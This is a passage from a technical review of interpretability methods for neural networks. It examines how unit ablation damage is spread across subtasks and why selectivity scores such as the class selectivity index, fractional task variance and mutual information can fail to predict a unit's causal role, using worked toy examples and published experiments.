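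Michaud and colleagues ran a more relevant test on the language model Llama-3.2-1B. They removed parts of the model, chosen either by estimated damage or at random, and retrained it on Python code. The randomly pruned model was worse at first, but the difference disappeared with training. In one comparison, the model pruned by estimated damage had regained the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. One would expect this result if the model had no distinct set of Python units. But enough retraining can also hide a real difference between two sets of units. The rankings were also partly unreliable, since the estimated scores for residual stream channels had almost no correlation with the true ones.

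### After group-lasso training

The entanglement in the parity networks is not permanent. Michaud and colleagues took the trained networks and trained them further with a group-lasso penalty, which adds this term to the loss:

λ × Σ √(sum of the squares of one unit's weights)

The outer sum runs over the units, and each unit's weights include its bias. Because of the square root, the pull on a unit's weights as a whole stays the same size however small they get, so a unit that doesn't reduce the loss enough to offset this pull shrinks all the way to zero. Without the square root, the pull on a weight would fade as the weight shrank, and many units would end up small but still active.

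Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on only {0,1,2} for 10,000 steps, with λ = 0.001 and 2,000 samples per step. The connections became visibly sparse. The researchers then recomputed the ablation scores and pruned again. They could now remove more units without losing {0,1,2}, and could not recover {3,4,5} at any level of pruning.

A network can therefore compute {0,1,2} without keeping any usable trace of {3,4,5}, so the sharing in the original networks was not necessary for the problem. This does not show that the original units were separable, because the further training changed them. The network may have forgotten {3,4,5} because the penalty pushed unnecessary units towards zero, because the training data contained no examples of that subtask, or both. Running the same 10,000 steps with λ = 0 would show how much of the forgetting came from the penalty.

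### How wide is the spread?

For an actual number, the best available toy study is the five-rule arithmetic network of Shi and colleagues, although they measured effects for each weight instead of each unit. Their network has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units, and they trained it 30 times under each condition. They estimated how strongly each weight affects each rule's outputs. If p₁, p₂, … p₅ are the shares of a weight's total effect that fall on the five rules, the weight's concentration is

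z = (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

The score z is 0 if the effect is equal on all five rules and 1 if it falls on a single rule. The summary score M is the average of z over the important weights, with stronger weights counting for more.

Without a sparsity penalty, the median M at the end of training was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the three hidden layers. Because the sum of the squared shares is 1/N, these scores convert to the effective number used earlier through N = 1/(0.2 + 0.8M), which gives about 2.4, 2.0 and 2.4. An important weight was therefore neither dedicated to one rule nor shared equally across all five, but typically affected the equivalent of a little over two.

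The real spread is probably somewhat wider. Shi and colleagues counted a weight's effect on a rule only if it was in the top quarter for that rule, and they squared the changes in output, which exaggerates the largest effects. Both choices raise M. A unit also has hundreds of weights, and these need not all favour the same rule. The three layers had similar scores, so without a penalty there was no steady move from sharing in early layers to specialisation in later ones. (That pattern did appear when they added an L1 penalty on the weights.)

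Like N, M doesn't show which rules are affected together, which would be useful to know for this network. Overlap between the composite rule a(a+b) and a² is unsurprising, since a(a+b) equals a² + ab. But a² and b² use different inputs and require the same operation, so weights that affect both would be good candidates for a reusable squaring mechanism.

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, studied a network with many more tasks. The network predicts features of 350 animals, and each of its 36 tasks covers one kind of feature, such as size or behaviour. A layer of only 24 units represents the current task, so the network could not give each task its own unit.

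Nam and colleagues zeroed these 24 units in different combinations and recorded which combinations still allowed correct answers on each task. They then measured how much knowing a working combination reduced uncertainty about which task the network was doing. Knowing the full combination reduced it by 82.6% on average over ten trained networks, while knowing whether a single unit was kept or zeroed reduced it by only about 4.21%.

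A low figure for single units isn't enough to show sharing, because a unit dedicated to one task would have an even lower one. If a unit is essential for one task and irrelevant to the other 35, combinations that work for those 35 tasks keep it half the time and zero it half the time. Knowing its state would therefore reduce the uncertainty about which task a combination works for by only about 0.5%. For a unit that is essential for half of the tasks and irrelevant to the rest, the reduction would be about 6%. The measured 4.21% is much closer to the figure for units that matter to many tasks, which agrees with the conclusion of Nam and colleagues. They ablated only the layer that represents the task, so the result doesn't extend to the units that process the animals.

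### Why would one unit matter to both families?

Ablating a unit in a CMSP network could damage both {0,1,2} and {3,4,5} for several reasons. One possibility is that the unit performs a computation that both families use, but we can't tell from an ablation score which explanation is right.

A shared computation is plausible here because all six atomic subtasks require the parity of three bits. The second hand-built network computes this parity with the same counting units, P, Q and R, for every subtask. We can test for a shared computation by copying unit activities from one input to another. On an input from subtask A with one relevant bit on, the activities of P, Q and R are 1, 0 and 0, and the output is 1. On an input from subtask B with two relevant bits on, they are 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 0. If we copy the three activities from the B input into the network while it processes the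 A input, it outputs 0, the parity of B's bits. If the B input also has one relevant bit on, copying changes nothing. The activities are interchangeable because the units use the same code for both subtasks.

This would fail if the overlap were accidental. A unit could count the relevant bits on A inputs but activate on B inputs only when all three relevant bits are on. Ablating it would damage both subtasks. But if each input had one relevant bit on, the unit's activity would be 1 for A and 0 for B. Copying the 0 into the run on the A input would then give the wrong answer, even though the two counts match.

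Lecomte and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a network can accidentally assign unrelated features to the same neuron even when it has enough neurons for all of them. By chance, the random starting weights favour the same neuron for two features, and training then preserves or strengthens the overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that this mechanism has theoretical support in simplified settings and that researchers have also observed it in trained models. It warns that a neuron's mixed responses don't reveal their cause. Likewise, if ablating a neuron damages several subtasks, the damage doesn't reveal why they share that neuron.

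There is also direct evidence that damage can spread between tasks with no common computation. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their input over time, on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared a task that requires responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli, and they describe the two as having no computational requirements in common. In networks whose units use the smooth tanh function, ablating the units most associated with either task damaged the other so much that the double dissociation score was 0.00.

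Comparing networks trained from different seeds could also help show whether overlap is accidental or comes from a common computation. Accidental overlap should pair different subtasks in different networks, while a common parity mechanism should affect all six atomic subtasks wherever it appears. I think the strong dependence on seed that Michaud and colleagues found fits accidental overlap slightly better, but gradient descent might also reach a common mechanism from only some starting points. Full damage tables for all 25 networks would help considerably in deciding between these explanations.

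A unit could also matter to every subtask because it is near the output. It might carry the final answer for whichever subtask is active. Its activity should then differ between labels 0 and 1 in the same way for all subtasks. Or it might supply a constant, like unit 3 in the four-unit network, where zeroing the unit did damage but replacing its activity with the mean did not. Michaud and colleagues removed units entirely, so their scores include any damage from lost constants. Repeating the measurements with mean replacement would show how much of the cross-family damage remains.

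Finally, removing a first-layer unit might do damage mainly by giving some second-layer units total inputs that never occurred during training, rather than by eliminating what the unit computes. If so, removing other units with equally strong outgoing signals should do similar damage to the same subtasks. Only some units had high scores on every subtask, which counts against a disturbance that every removal causes equally but doesn't rule out one that grows with the strength of the unit's signal.

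The parity experiments lack a control for the number of neurons removed, but a study of larger models included one. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) examined two models that process both images and text, on four tasks that included answering questions about pictures and reading text in them. For each task, the study compared removing the most damaging group of shared neurons with removing random groups of the same size, averaged over ten draws. Removing the random groups did much less damage, so the number of neurons removed could not account for the effect.

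*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that disabling the neurons most important for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but affected tasks outside the language domain by less than 0.5%. This is the pattern one would hope for from well-separated task families. However, each ablation involved only 0.1% of the model's neurons. A single unit is a much larger fraction of a small network, so general disruption is a more serious possibility there.

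### Earlier ablations in control networks

Researchers had looked for separate abilities in small networks before the parity experiments, mostly by removing groups of units. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied five networks separately trained to guide a robot's metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They divided each network's second-to-last layer into ten groups of neighbouring units, zeroed one group at a time, and recorded how the robot's sideways movement and rotation changed on 24 images.

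Removing a group shifted the output in one direction, whatever the image showed, and only a few groups caused large shifts. When Lillian and colleagues sorted all 50 groups by their effects, six clusters fit best, and each cluster contained groups from at least four of the five networks. They took this as clear evidence of localised functions. No single removal completely destroyed a network's ability to perform an action, which they attributed to several groups working together.

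The consistent direction is weaker evidence than it seems. A ReLU unit's activity is never negative, so removing one that feeds directly into the output always shifts the output in the same direction, which depends on the sign of the unit's outgoing weight. Even removing a unit that supplied a constant would produce a consistent shift. To show that a group was specifically responsible for left turns, one would need to find that removing it affected left-turning wires more than others.

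Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, ablated agents trained by reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards by trial and error. The three tasks were to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, to swing up a pendulum without a cart, and to balance a pole that starts upright on a cart. The networks had 400 units in the first hidden layer and 300 in the second. Meyes and colleagues zeroed blocks of neighbouring units, from 5% to 90% of a layer, moving the block along the layer ten units at a time.

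Zeroing 30% of the first layer usually hurt performance on both swing-up tasks but had no effect on balancing alone. Zeroing 30% of the second layer nearly always hurt performance on the two tasks with a cart, but in many cases left the pendulum task unharmed. Meyes and colleagues suggested that the first layer represents how to swing up a pole and the second how to control a cart. A few ablations improved performance, perhaps because some units had been interfering with each other.

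The agent learned the pendulum and balancing tasks in separate training runs, so the apparent double dissociation between the two layers compares different networks rather than subtasks within one. A network that only has to balance a pole never needs to learn to swing one up, and it may have many unused units in its first layer. Meyes and colleagues mention unused capacity as a possible reason for harmless ablations.

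Removing units in blocks would be a problem even in a single network with several subtasks. Suppose half the units in the 400-unit layer serve only subtask A and the other half serve only subtask B, in random order. The smallest block contains 20 units, and the chance that all 20 serve the same subtask is about 1.2 in a million. Almost every block would therefore damage both subtasks, and the whole layer would appear to be shared even though it has no shared units.

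## What does a selectivity score measure, and how can it differ from a causal role?

A selectivity score describes how unequally a unit responds to different subtasks. It uses only recorded activity, so one run through the test inputs is enough to score every unit, while a damage table needs a separate run for each ablation. But the usual scores summarise activity in different ways, and each leaves out something that affects the damage.

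### The formulas

Morcos and colleagues modelled their class selectivity index on measures that neuroscientists use for single neurons. Take the unit's mean activity on each class, call the highest of these means μ_max, and average the means of the other classes to get μ_rest. Then

class selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

In a multitask network, subtasks can take the place of classes. The index is 0 if the unit has the same mean activity on every subtask, and 1 if it is active on only one. Because the index depends only on means, a steady activity of 1 counts the same as an activity of 2 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. The index is guaranteed to fall between 0 and 1 only if activity is never negative, which is true of ReLU units but not of tanh units. For example, a tanh unit with a mean of 0.5 on subtask A and −0.4 on subtask B would get a meaningless index of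 0.9/0.1 = 9.

For recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks, researchers often use the task variance instead:

TV(A) = average over A's inputs of (activity − mean activity on A)²

Activity in a recurrent network changes over time, so they compute the variance across trials at each time step and then average over the time steps. The fractional task variance compares two subtasks:

FTV(A, B) = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B))

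A unit's fractional task variance (FTV) is +1 if its activity varies only within subtask A, and −1 if it varies only within subtask B. The FTV does not depend on the unit's mean activity in either subtask. If a unit is on at a constant level throughout A and off throughout B, both variances are zero and the FTV is undefined, even though the unit's activity distinguishes the two subtasks.

*Decoding the Enigma* (Sikarwar and Zhang, 2023) applied FTV to networks trained on ten memory tasks. A unit with an FTV of 0 is equally variable in the two tasks being compared, but its mean activity could be very different in each. The paper describes such a unit as equally active in both tasks, which is not strictly accurate. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* also uses FTV to compare five tasks, and it silences whole clusters of neurons to test how much the network depends on them.

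Mutual information measures how much a unit's activity reveals about a class or subtask Y:

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

Here T is the activity sorted into bins. H(T) = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which bin the activity falls in, and H(T | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used only two bins. For ReLU units they put the boundary at zero, so T records only whether the unit is active. They found that finer bins gave much the same ranking of units. With two bins, however, an activity of 0.01 counts the same as one of 100. Mutual information also doesn't show which subtask the unit is selective for.

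Here are the first three measures for the four-unit network, alongside the damage from zeroing each unit. In each pair, the value for A comes first.

| | Mean activity | Class selectivity index | Task variance | FTV(A, B) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | +1 | 2, 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 2 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | undefined | 1, 1 |
| Unit 4 | 1.5, 0 | 1 | 2.25, 0 | +1 | 0, 0 |

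Units 1 and 4 both count as perfectly selective for A, but unit 4 does nothing. Both subtasks depend on unit 3, even though its index is 0 and its FTV is undefined. A researcher who excludes units with almost no task variance, a sensible way to avoid dividing by zero, would never see unit 3 in the results.

Mutual information doesn't help here. With two bins, units 1, 2 and 4 each carry only about 0.31 of a possible 1 bit about the subtask, because each is inactive on three of the four inputs and its inactivity leaves the subtask uncertain. Unit 3 carries no information about the subtask.

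### Mean, variance and outgoing weight

The damage formula given earlier, for a network with a linear output and no baseline error, shows what is missing from these scores. For zeroing, it becomes:

damage = (outgoing weight)² × (task variance + mean activity²)

The class selectivity index uses the mean without the variance, and FTV uses the variance without the mean. Neither uses the weight. Consider three more units, each with an outgoing weight of 1, in a network of this kind whose answers are exactly right while the units are in place:

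| | A+ | A− | B+ | B− | Class selectivity index | FTV(A, B) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit U | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 1, 0 |
| Unit V | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 2, 1 |
| Unit W | 9 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 101, 5 |

Unit U only signals which subtask the input belongs to. It is dedicated to A, but FTV does not detect this. Unit V has no preference according to the class selectivity index and a perfect preference according to FTV, while the damage from zeroing it indicates a partial preference. Unit W has an FTV of 0, although zeroing it does about 20 times as much damage to A as to B.

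The outgoing weight multiplies both damages equally, so it cancels out of their ratio. In a network this simple, one could therefore predict the ratio from the unit's average squared activity on A and on B, without any ablation. The weight would still determine whether the damage was large or negligible. The prediction fails when each subtask has its own outputs, as in the five-rule network of Shi and colleagues, or when ReLU units or decision thresholds lie between the unit and the answer.

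### Cases in which activity and damage disagree

Unit 4 is an extreme case: its outgoing weight is 0, so it has no influence on the output. If that weight were 0.1, and the rest of the network were adjusted to keep the answers right, zeroing the unit would damage A by 0.045, but its selectivity scores would be the same.

Conversely, a unit with weak activity can have a large effect on the output if its outgoing weight is large. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, found such a unit in a recurrent network of 36 units that predicted a chaotic time series. They estimated each unit's contribution by adding it to many combinations of the other units and averaging the resulting changes in the output. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution was large. The unit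 with the largest outgoing weight also had a small range of activity and a contribution that varied widely, while the unit with the smallest weight had a wide range of activity and a contribution that varied little. This pattern held across 50 random seeds.

The gap between selectivity and causal role may be unusually wide in this network, because training adjusted only the output weights and left the random connections between units fixed. Training could therefore use a faint signal only by giving it a large weight. When training can change every connection, it can also strengthen the signal itself.

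Ratios also hide absolute size. Dividing all of unit 1's activities by 100 gives it an activity of 0.02 on A+ and 0 elsewhere. Its index and FTV are still 1, but it now shifts the output by only 0.02, and losing that shift raises the loss of an otherwise correct network by 0.0002 instead of 2. Sikarwar and Zhang also rescaled each unit's task variances so that the largest was 1. This makes patterns easier to compare across units, but it also makes a nearly silent unit look as strongly involved as any other. Reporting the unscaled variance alongside the ratio is an easy remedy.

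Unit 3 supplies a constant offset. Its activity is the same for every input, so any measure of selectivity should give it a low score, but deleting it along with other unselective units would break the network.

A unit's contributions can also cancel on the way to the output. Suppose a first-layer unit has an activity of 2 on A and 0 on B. It connects with a weight of 1 to each of two second-layer units, whose outgoing weights are 1 and −1. Other inputs keep both second-layer units well above zero. On A, the first-layer unit adds 2 to the output through one of them and subtracts 2 through the other. Zeroing it therefore leaves the output unchanged, even though its selectivity index is 1 and none of the weights along either route is small.

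Two units whose effects cancel can each look important when ablated alone, even though removing both would do no harm. For example, if both have an activity of 3 on subtask A and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1, their contributions to the output sum to zero, but zeroing either one changes the output by 3.

Recurrent networks can use this kind of cancellation. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes networks that remember a stimulus and respond to it later. During the delay, they hold the memory in an "output null space", a set of activity patterns whose contributions to the output cancel. One cluster of units helps turn the memory into a pattern that does drive the output. Lesioning that cluster hurt only tasks with a delayed response, and it disrupted the network's activity during the response period but not while the stimulus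 was present. Activity with no immediate effect on the output can therefore be essential later in the same trial.

### Unequal safety margins

Selectivity and damage can even point to opposite subtasks. Take a unit with an activity of 10 on every A input and 1 on every B input, and an outgoing weight of 1. Its class selectivity index is (10 − 1)/(10 + 1), or about 0.82, in favour of A. Suppose the network answers correctly when its output is above a threshold, and that the output exceeds this threshold by 100 on A and by 0.5 on B. Here is what zeroing the unit does:

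| | Activity | Margin before | Margin after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask A | 10 | 100 | 90 | still correct |
| Subtask B | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | now wrong |

Ablating the unit doesn't change accuracy on A but reduces accuracy on B to zero, so a unit that is mainly an A unit by activity is dedicated to B by its effect on accuracy. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives the general condition that removing a component flips a decision only if the component contributed more than the margin.

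Whether the disagreement appears depends on how one measures damage. If the targets were the intact network's outputs, squared error would rise by 100 on A and by 1 on B, in line with the unit's activity. The logistic loss, which many classifiers use, gives nearly the same result as accuracy. It equals log(1 + e^(−margin)), so it rises by 0.5 on B and by a negligible amount on A.

Removing a unit with no selectivity can also reduce accuracy on only one subtask. Suppose a unit always contributes −1 to the output, the threshold is zero, and the intact outputs are 5 and −5 on A and 0.5 and −0.5 on B. Removing the unit raises each output by 1. Only the −0.5 output crosses the threshold, rising to 0.5, so only B loses accuracy even though the unit's selectivity index is 0.

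A smooth nonlinearity later in the network has a similar effect. How much a given activity matters depends on everything else that arrives at the same place, which Fakhar and colleagues illustrate by adding up a set of signals and passing the total through tanh. Removing a signal of 1 changes the result by about 0.0006 if the total is 5, but by 0.76 if the total is 1.

When a decision has a wide margin, ablation can also miss a unit's ability to change it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* constructs a decision with a margin of 1, to which each component contributes one half. Zeroing any one component leaves a margin of one half, so the answer stands and no single component appears to matter. But replacing any one component's activity with its activity on an input with the opposite answer moves the output by 1.5, which is enough to flip the decision.

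### What does selectivity guarantee?

If a unit outputs zero on every input of subtask B, zeroing it cannot damage performance on B. The ablation replaces a zero with a zero, so every later layer computes the same thing as before. This is true for any outgoing weights, any number of later layers and any measure of damage, and also when a whole group of such units is zeroed together.

A ReLU unit with a class selectivity index of exactly 1 meets this condition, because its activity is never negative and so can average zero on the other subtasks only if it is always zero there. An index of 0.99 is not enough, since the unit still has some activity on the other subtasks.

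An FTV of +1 does not guarantee that zeroing a unit leaves B unharmed. Unit V has this score, but its activity on B is always 1, and zeroing it damages performance there. An FTV of +1 does guarantee that replacing the unit's activity with its mean on B leaves B unharmed, because the activity on B always equals that mean. Each score therefore gives a guarantee for a different kind of ablation.

Saha and colleagues used FTV to choose which units to ablate. In their tanh networks, 30% of the units counted as specialised for one of the two tasks, but ablating them did not produce a double dissociation. This may be partly because a tanh unit that stays close to 1 or −1 throughout a task counts as uninvolved under FTV, even though zeroing it removes a strong, steady signal. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and the activity of softplus units can fall close to zero. In networks with these units,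 74% counted as specialised, and ablating them did produce a double dissociation.

Zeroing a unit can't change the network's answer on inputs where the unit was already inactive, so accuracy can't fall by more than the share of inputs on which the unit was active. If a unit is active on 4% of B's inputs, zeroing it lowers accuracy on B by at most 4 percentage points. The same limit applies to the subtask that a unit is selective for. A unit that is active on one in 1,000 of A's inputs and on none of B's has a perfect selectivity index for A, but zeroing it lowers accuracy on A by at most 0.1 percentage points. The rise in loss has no such limit, because a few confident mistakes can greatly increase the average loss.

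In practice, researchers see only a sample of a subtask's inputs. If a unit is active on 0.1% of subtask B's inputs, there is about a 13.5% chance that 2,000 randomly chosen inputs will include none of them, and the unit will seem inactive on B.

Ablating a unit that is active on a subtask doesn't necessarily damage that subtask, because the unit's activity may have no outgoing influence, its effects may cancel out, or they may be too small to use up the safety margin. A ReLU unit with an index of 1 for A may therefore be dedicated to A or useless, and ablation is the only way to tell which. It can't be shared, because zeroing it can't damage any other subtask.

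Replacing activity with its overall mean breaks the guarantee, because it gives the unit a nonzero output on B, where its output is normally zero, as happened with unit 1. The problem grows if the unit's preferred subtask is more common. If A makes up 90% of the inputs, unit 1's overall mean rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Mean replacement then does damage of 1.01 to A and 0.81 to B. The effective number of subtasks damaged is about 1.98, so the unit looks almost equally shared between A and B even though it is inactive on B.

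### Which units count as selective?

Even as a description of activity, selectivity depends on the index. Suppose a network has four equally common subtasks, and some of its units have an activity of either 1 or 0 throughout each subtask. The table below also includes Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity, which Amjad and colleagues proposed. For each class, it compares the distribution of the unit's activity on that class with the distribution over all inputs, and the score is the largest difference:

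KL selectivity = max over y of Σ P(t | y) log₂ [P(t | y) / P(t)]

| Active on | Class selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) | Zeroing can damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.81 | 2 | A |
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | A and B |
| B, C and D | 0.2 | 0.81 | 2 | B, C and D |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | all four |

The first unit scores highest on the class selectivity index, while the second scores highest on mutual information. Both information measures give the same score to a unit that is on only for A and a unit that is off only for A. Yet zeroing the unit that is on for A can damage only A, while zeroing the unit that is off for A can damage everything except A.

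Morcos and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in trained image classifiers. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activity during training, lowered the units' class selectivity index but raised their mutual information with the class. They concluded that it tends to make units carry information about several classes rather than concentrate on one. Someone who measured only mutual information might have concluded that batch normalization made the units more specialised.

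Neuroscientists also have to decide whether reduced activity counts as selectivity. *INTENSE* (2026) compares a regression method with an information-based method for finding neurons selective for running speed in the same hippocampal recordings. The regression method picked out 72 cells that the information-based method did not, and 45 of these were less active at higher speeds. The information-based method is designed to exclude such cells, so much of the difference between the results comes from the definition of selectivity.

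Indices also disagree because they treat variability differently. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) applied four indices to one image network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The first, a face selectivity index, requires a unit to respond roughly twice as strongly to faces as to other images. The second, d′, divides the difference between the two mean responses by their typical spread. The other two were statistical tests of whether a unit responded more to faces.

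The face selectivity index classified up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective, while none of the other three indices classified more than 3% that way. But when Lado and Dobs pooled the units into kernels (sets of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image), d′ identified the largest share as face-selective, up to 35%.

The two measures can disagree. A unit with mean responses of 2 to faces and 1 to objects has an index of 0.33, which is above the study's cut-off of 0.3. But if its responses have a standard deviation of 10, its d′ is only 0.1, far below the cut-off of 0.65. A unit with means of 11 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1 meets the d′ cut-off, with a d′ of 1, but not the index cut-off, with an index of about 0.05.

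From the middle layers onward, the indices agreed more closely in the trained network than in an untrained one. Lado and Dobs also trained classifiers to identify faces from the activity of equal-sized sets of kernels, one set chosen by each index. The classifiers did about equally well with all four sets, so the choice of index made little difference to how much information about faces the chosen kernels contained. But this doesn't show that the network used that information, and none of the four indices ranked kernels in an order that closely matched the effects of lesioning them.

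A unit with a high mean activation on one class may still respond most strongly to images from other classes. AlexNet, an early image classifier, contains a unit that scores 0.94 on an index of class means like the one defined above. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports that only 11% of the 100 images that activated this unit most belonged to its preferred class. This percentage is the unit's precision. Across the network's units, the correlation between precision and the index was only 0.38.

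For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with 50 images each. A unit has an activity of 1 on every image of its preferred class. On the other 49,950 images, its activity is 10 for 150 of them and 0 for the rest. Its mean activity over the other classes is about 0.03, so the index is 0.94. But its 100 strongest responses are all to images from those other classes, so the precision is zero.

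Training a network to be selective can widen this gap. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes networks trained with an extra term that raises or lowers the class selectivity index. Precision mostly moved in the same direction as the index, but less consistently when the pressure towards selectivity was strong. The paper's explanation is that a unit can maximise the index by rarely being active, which does not maximise precision. The study also avoids selectivity measures that depend on the network's accuracy, because they would confound its test of how selectivity affects accuracy.

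A selectivity score also depends on which subtasks are compared. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) divides a unit's response to one concept by the sum of its responses to all the concepts tested, and notes that the score tends to be higher when fewer concepts are tested. The class selectivity index has a related problem in CMSP networks. Suppose a unit has a mean activity of 1 on the atomic subtask {0} and on the composite {0,1,2}, and is silent on the other six subtasks. Its index is 1 when measured over the atomic subtasks alone but 0.75 when measured over all eight, even though the unit serves only one family.

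Using mutual information also requires deciding whether Y is the subtask or the correct answer. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two binary units, where the class is 1 if exactly one of them is active. Neither unit alone carries any information about the class, but together they determine it.

Parity works the same way. In the second hand-built network, each first-layer unit encodes one task bit of one subtask. The unit for A's first bit carries about 0.32 bits of information about which subtask is active, if the three subtasks are equally common. It carries no information about the correct answer on A, because the parity of three random bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is. Yet zeroing the unit makes the network answer A incorrectly whenever that bit is on, so accuracy on A falls by 50 points, to chance.

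## How well has selectivity predicted damage in experiments?

Selectivity has been a poor predictor of how much an ablation harms a network's overall performance. It has better predicted which classes or subtasks suffer, especially when researchers removed whole groups of units. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers studied between 2018 and 2023, where classes are only a stand-in for subtasks. A classifier applies one rule to every image, and its input contains nothing like a control bit. The correlations may therefore differ in size in networks with several subtasks, although the reasons they are high or low often still apply.

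### The dispute over image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues argued in 2018 that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. Their smallest network was an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They zeroed one unit at a time, recorded the rise in test loss over all ten digits together, and compared it with the unit's class selectivity index. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares only rankings. It is 1 if zeroing a more selective unit always does more damage, −1 if it always does less, and close to 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

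The correlation between selectivity and damage in the digit network was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with almost no damage. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428. The units in this network were whole filters, and removing the more selective ones tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information predicted damage no better than the class selectivity index did.

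Other researchers had found that the total size of a filter's weights predicts damage well, so Morcos and colleagues also compared selectivity with weight size. The two were unrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively related in the CIFAR-10 network. The team concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying a network through such units could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. In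 the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, yet no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Both sets of findings can be true, because overall accuracy here is the average of 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points on one class lowers that average by only 0.06 points.

Looking at the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of a useless unit, since some class will do badly by chance. Suppose an ablation gave each of the 200 test pictures per class a 1% chance of changing from right to wrong and a 1% chance of changing from wrong to right. The worst class would then seem to lose about 3 percentage points even if the unit had no special connection with it. Chance on this scale can't explain losses of 23 or 50 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing random mixtures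 of a layer's units did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing individual units.

Zhou and colleagues described the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss its removal caused on a single class as particularly strong. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review by two of the researchers behind the original paper and a third colleague, called the same correlation "relatively weak" and put it at about −0.22. The sign is negative because Zhou and colleagues recorded losses as negative numbers, so removing more selective units tended to do more damage. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation between units. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

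Selectivity did better at predicting which class ablating a unit would damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this from the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, using units from three networks. It was right for 38.1% of units from two other networks with different seeds, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. The prediction was still wrong for most units, so a unit's preferred class is not a reliable guide to its role.

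### How an average hides a dedicated unit

Averaging accuracy over subtasks hides damage concentrated in one of them, as averaging over classes does. In the parity problem with 500 subtasks, a unit whose ablation reduces one subtask to guessing lowers accuracy by 50 points on that subtask but by only 0.1 points on average. A unit whose ablation lowers accuracy by one point on every subtask looks ten times as important.

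Judged by average damage, selectivity can even look misleading when it is a perfect guide to where the damage falls. Suppose a network has ten equally common subtasks. Each unit is equally active on some of them and silent on the rest, and zeroing it costs 20 points on every subtask where it is active:

| Subtasks on which the unit is active | Class selectivity index | Average damage | Largest damage | N |
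|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The rank correlation between selectivity and average damage is −1, so ablating a more selective unit causes less average damage. Selectivity doesn't predict the largest damage, because that is the same for every unit. It ranks the units perfectly by N, the effective number of subtasks damaged.

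We would therefore expect a negative correlation like the one in the CIFAR-10 network if selective units each served one class and unselective units served many, so it isn't evidence that selectivity misrepresents what units do. Zhou and colleagues used the largest single-class loss, which keeps averaging from hiding units that serve one class, but this still measures how severe the damage is. Selectivity is unlikely to predict severity well because it doesn't include the outgoing weight. Testing whether it can distinguish dedicated units from shared ones would require comparing it with how the damage is spread across classes.

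### Comparing units from different layers

Analyzing units from different layers together can also hide a relationship between selectivity and damage. Amjad and colleagues trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 100 units on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and larger MLPs on CIFAR-10. They repeated each setting with 35 or 50 seeds. They ranked the units by mutual information or KL selectivity and zeroed more and more of them, starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking.

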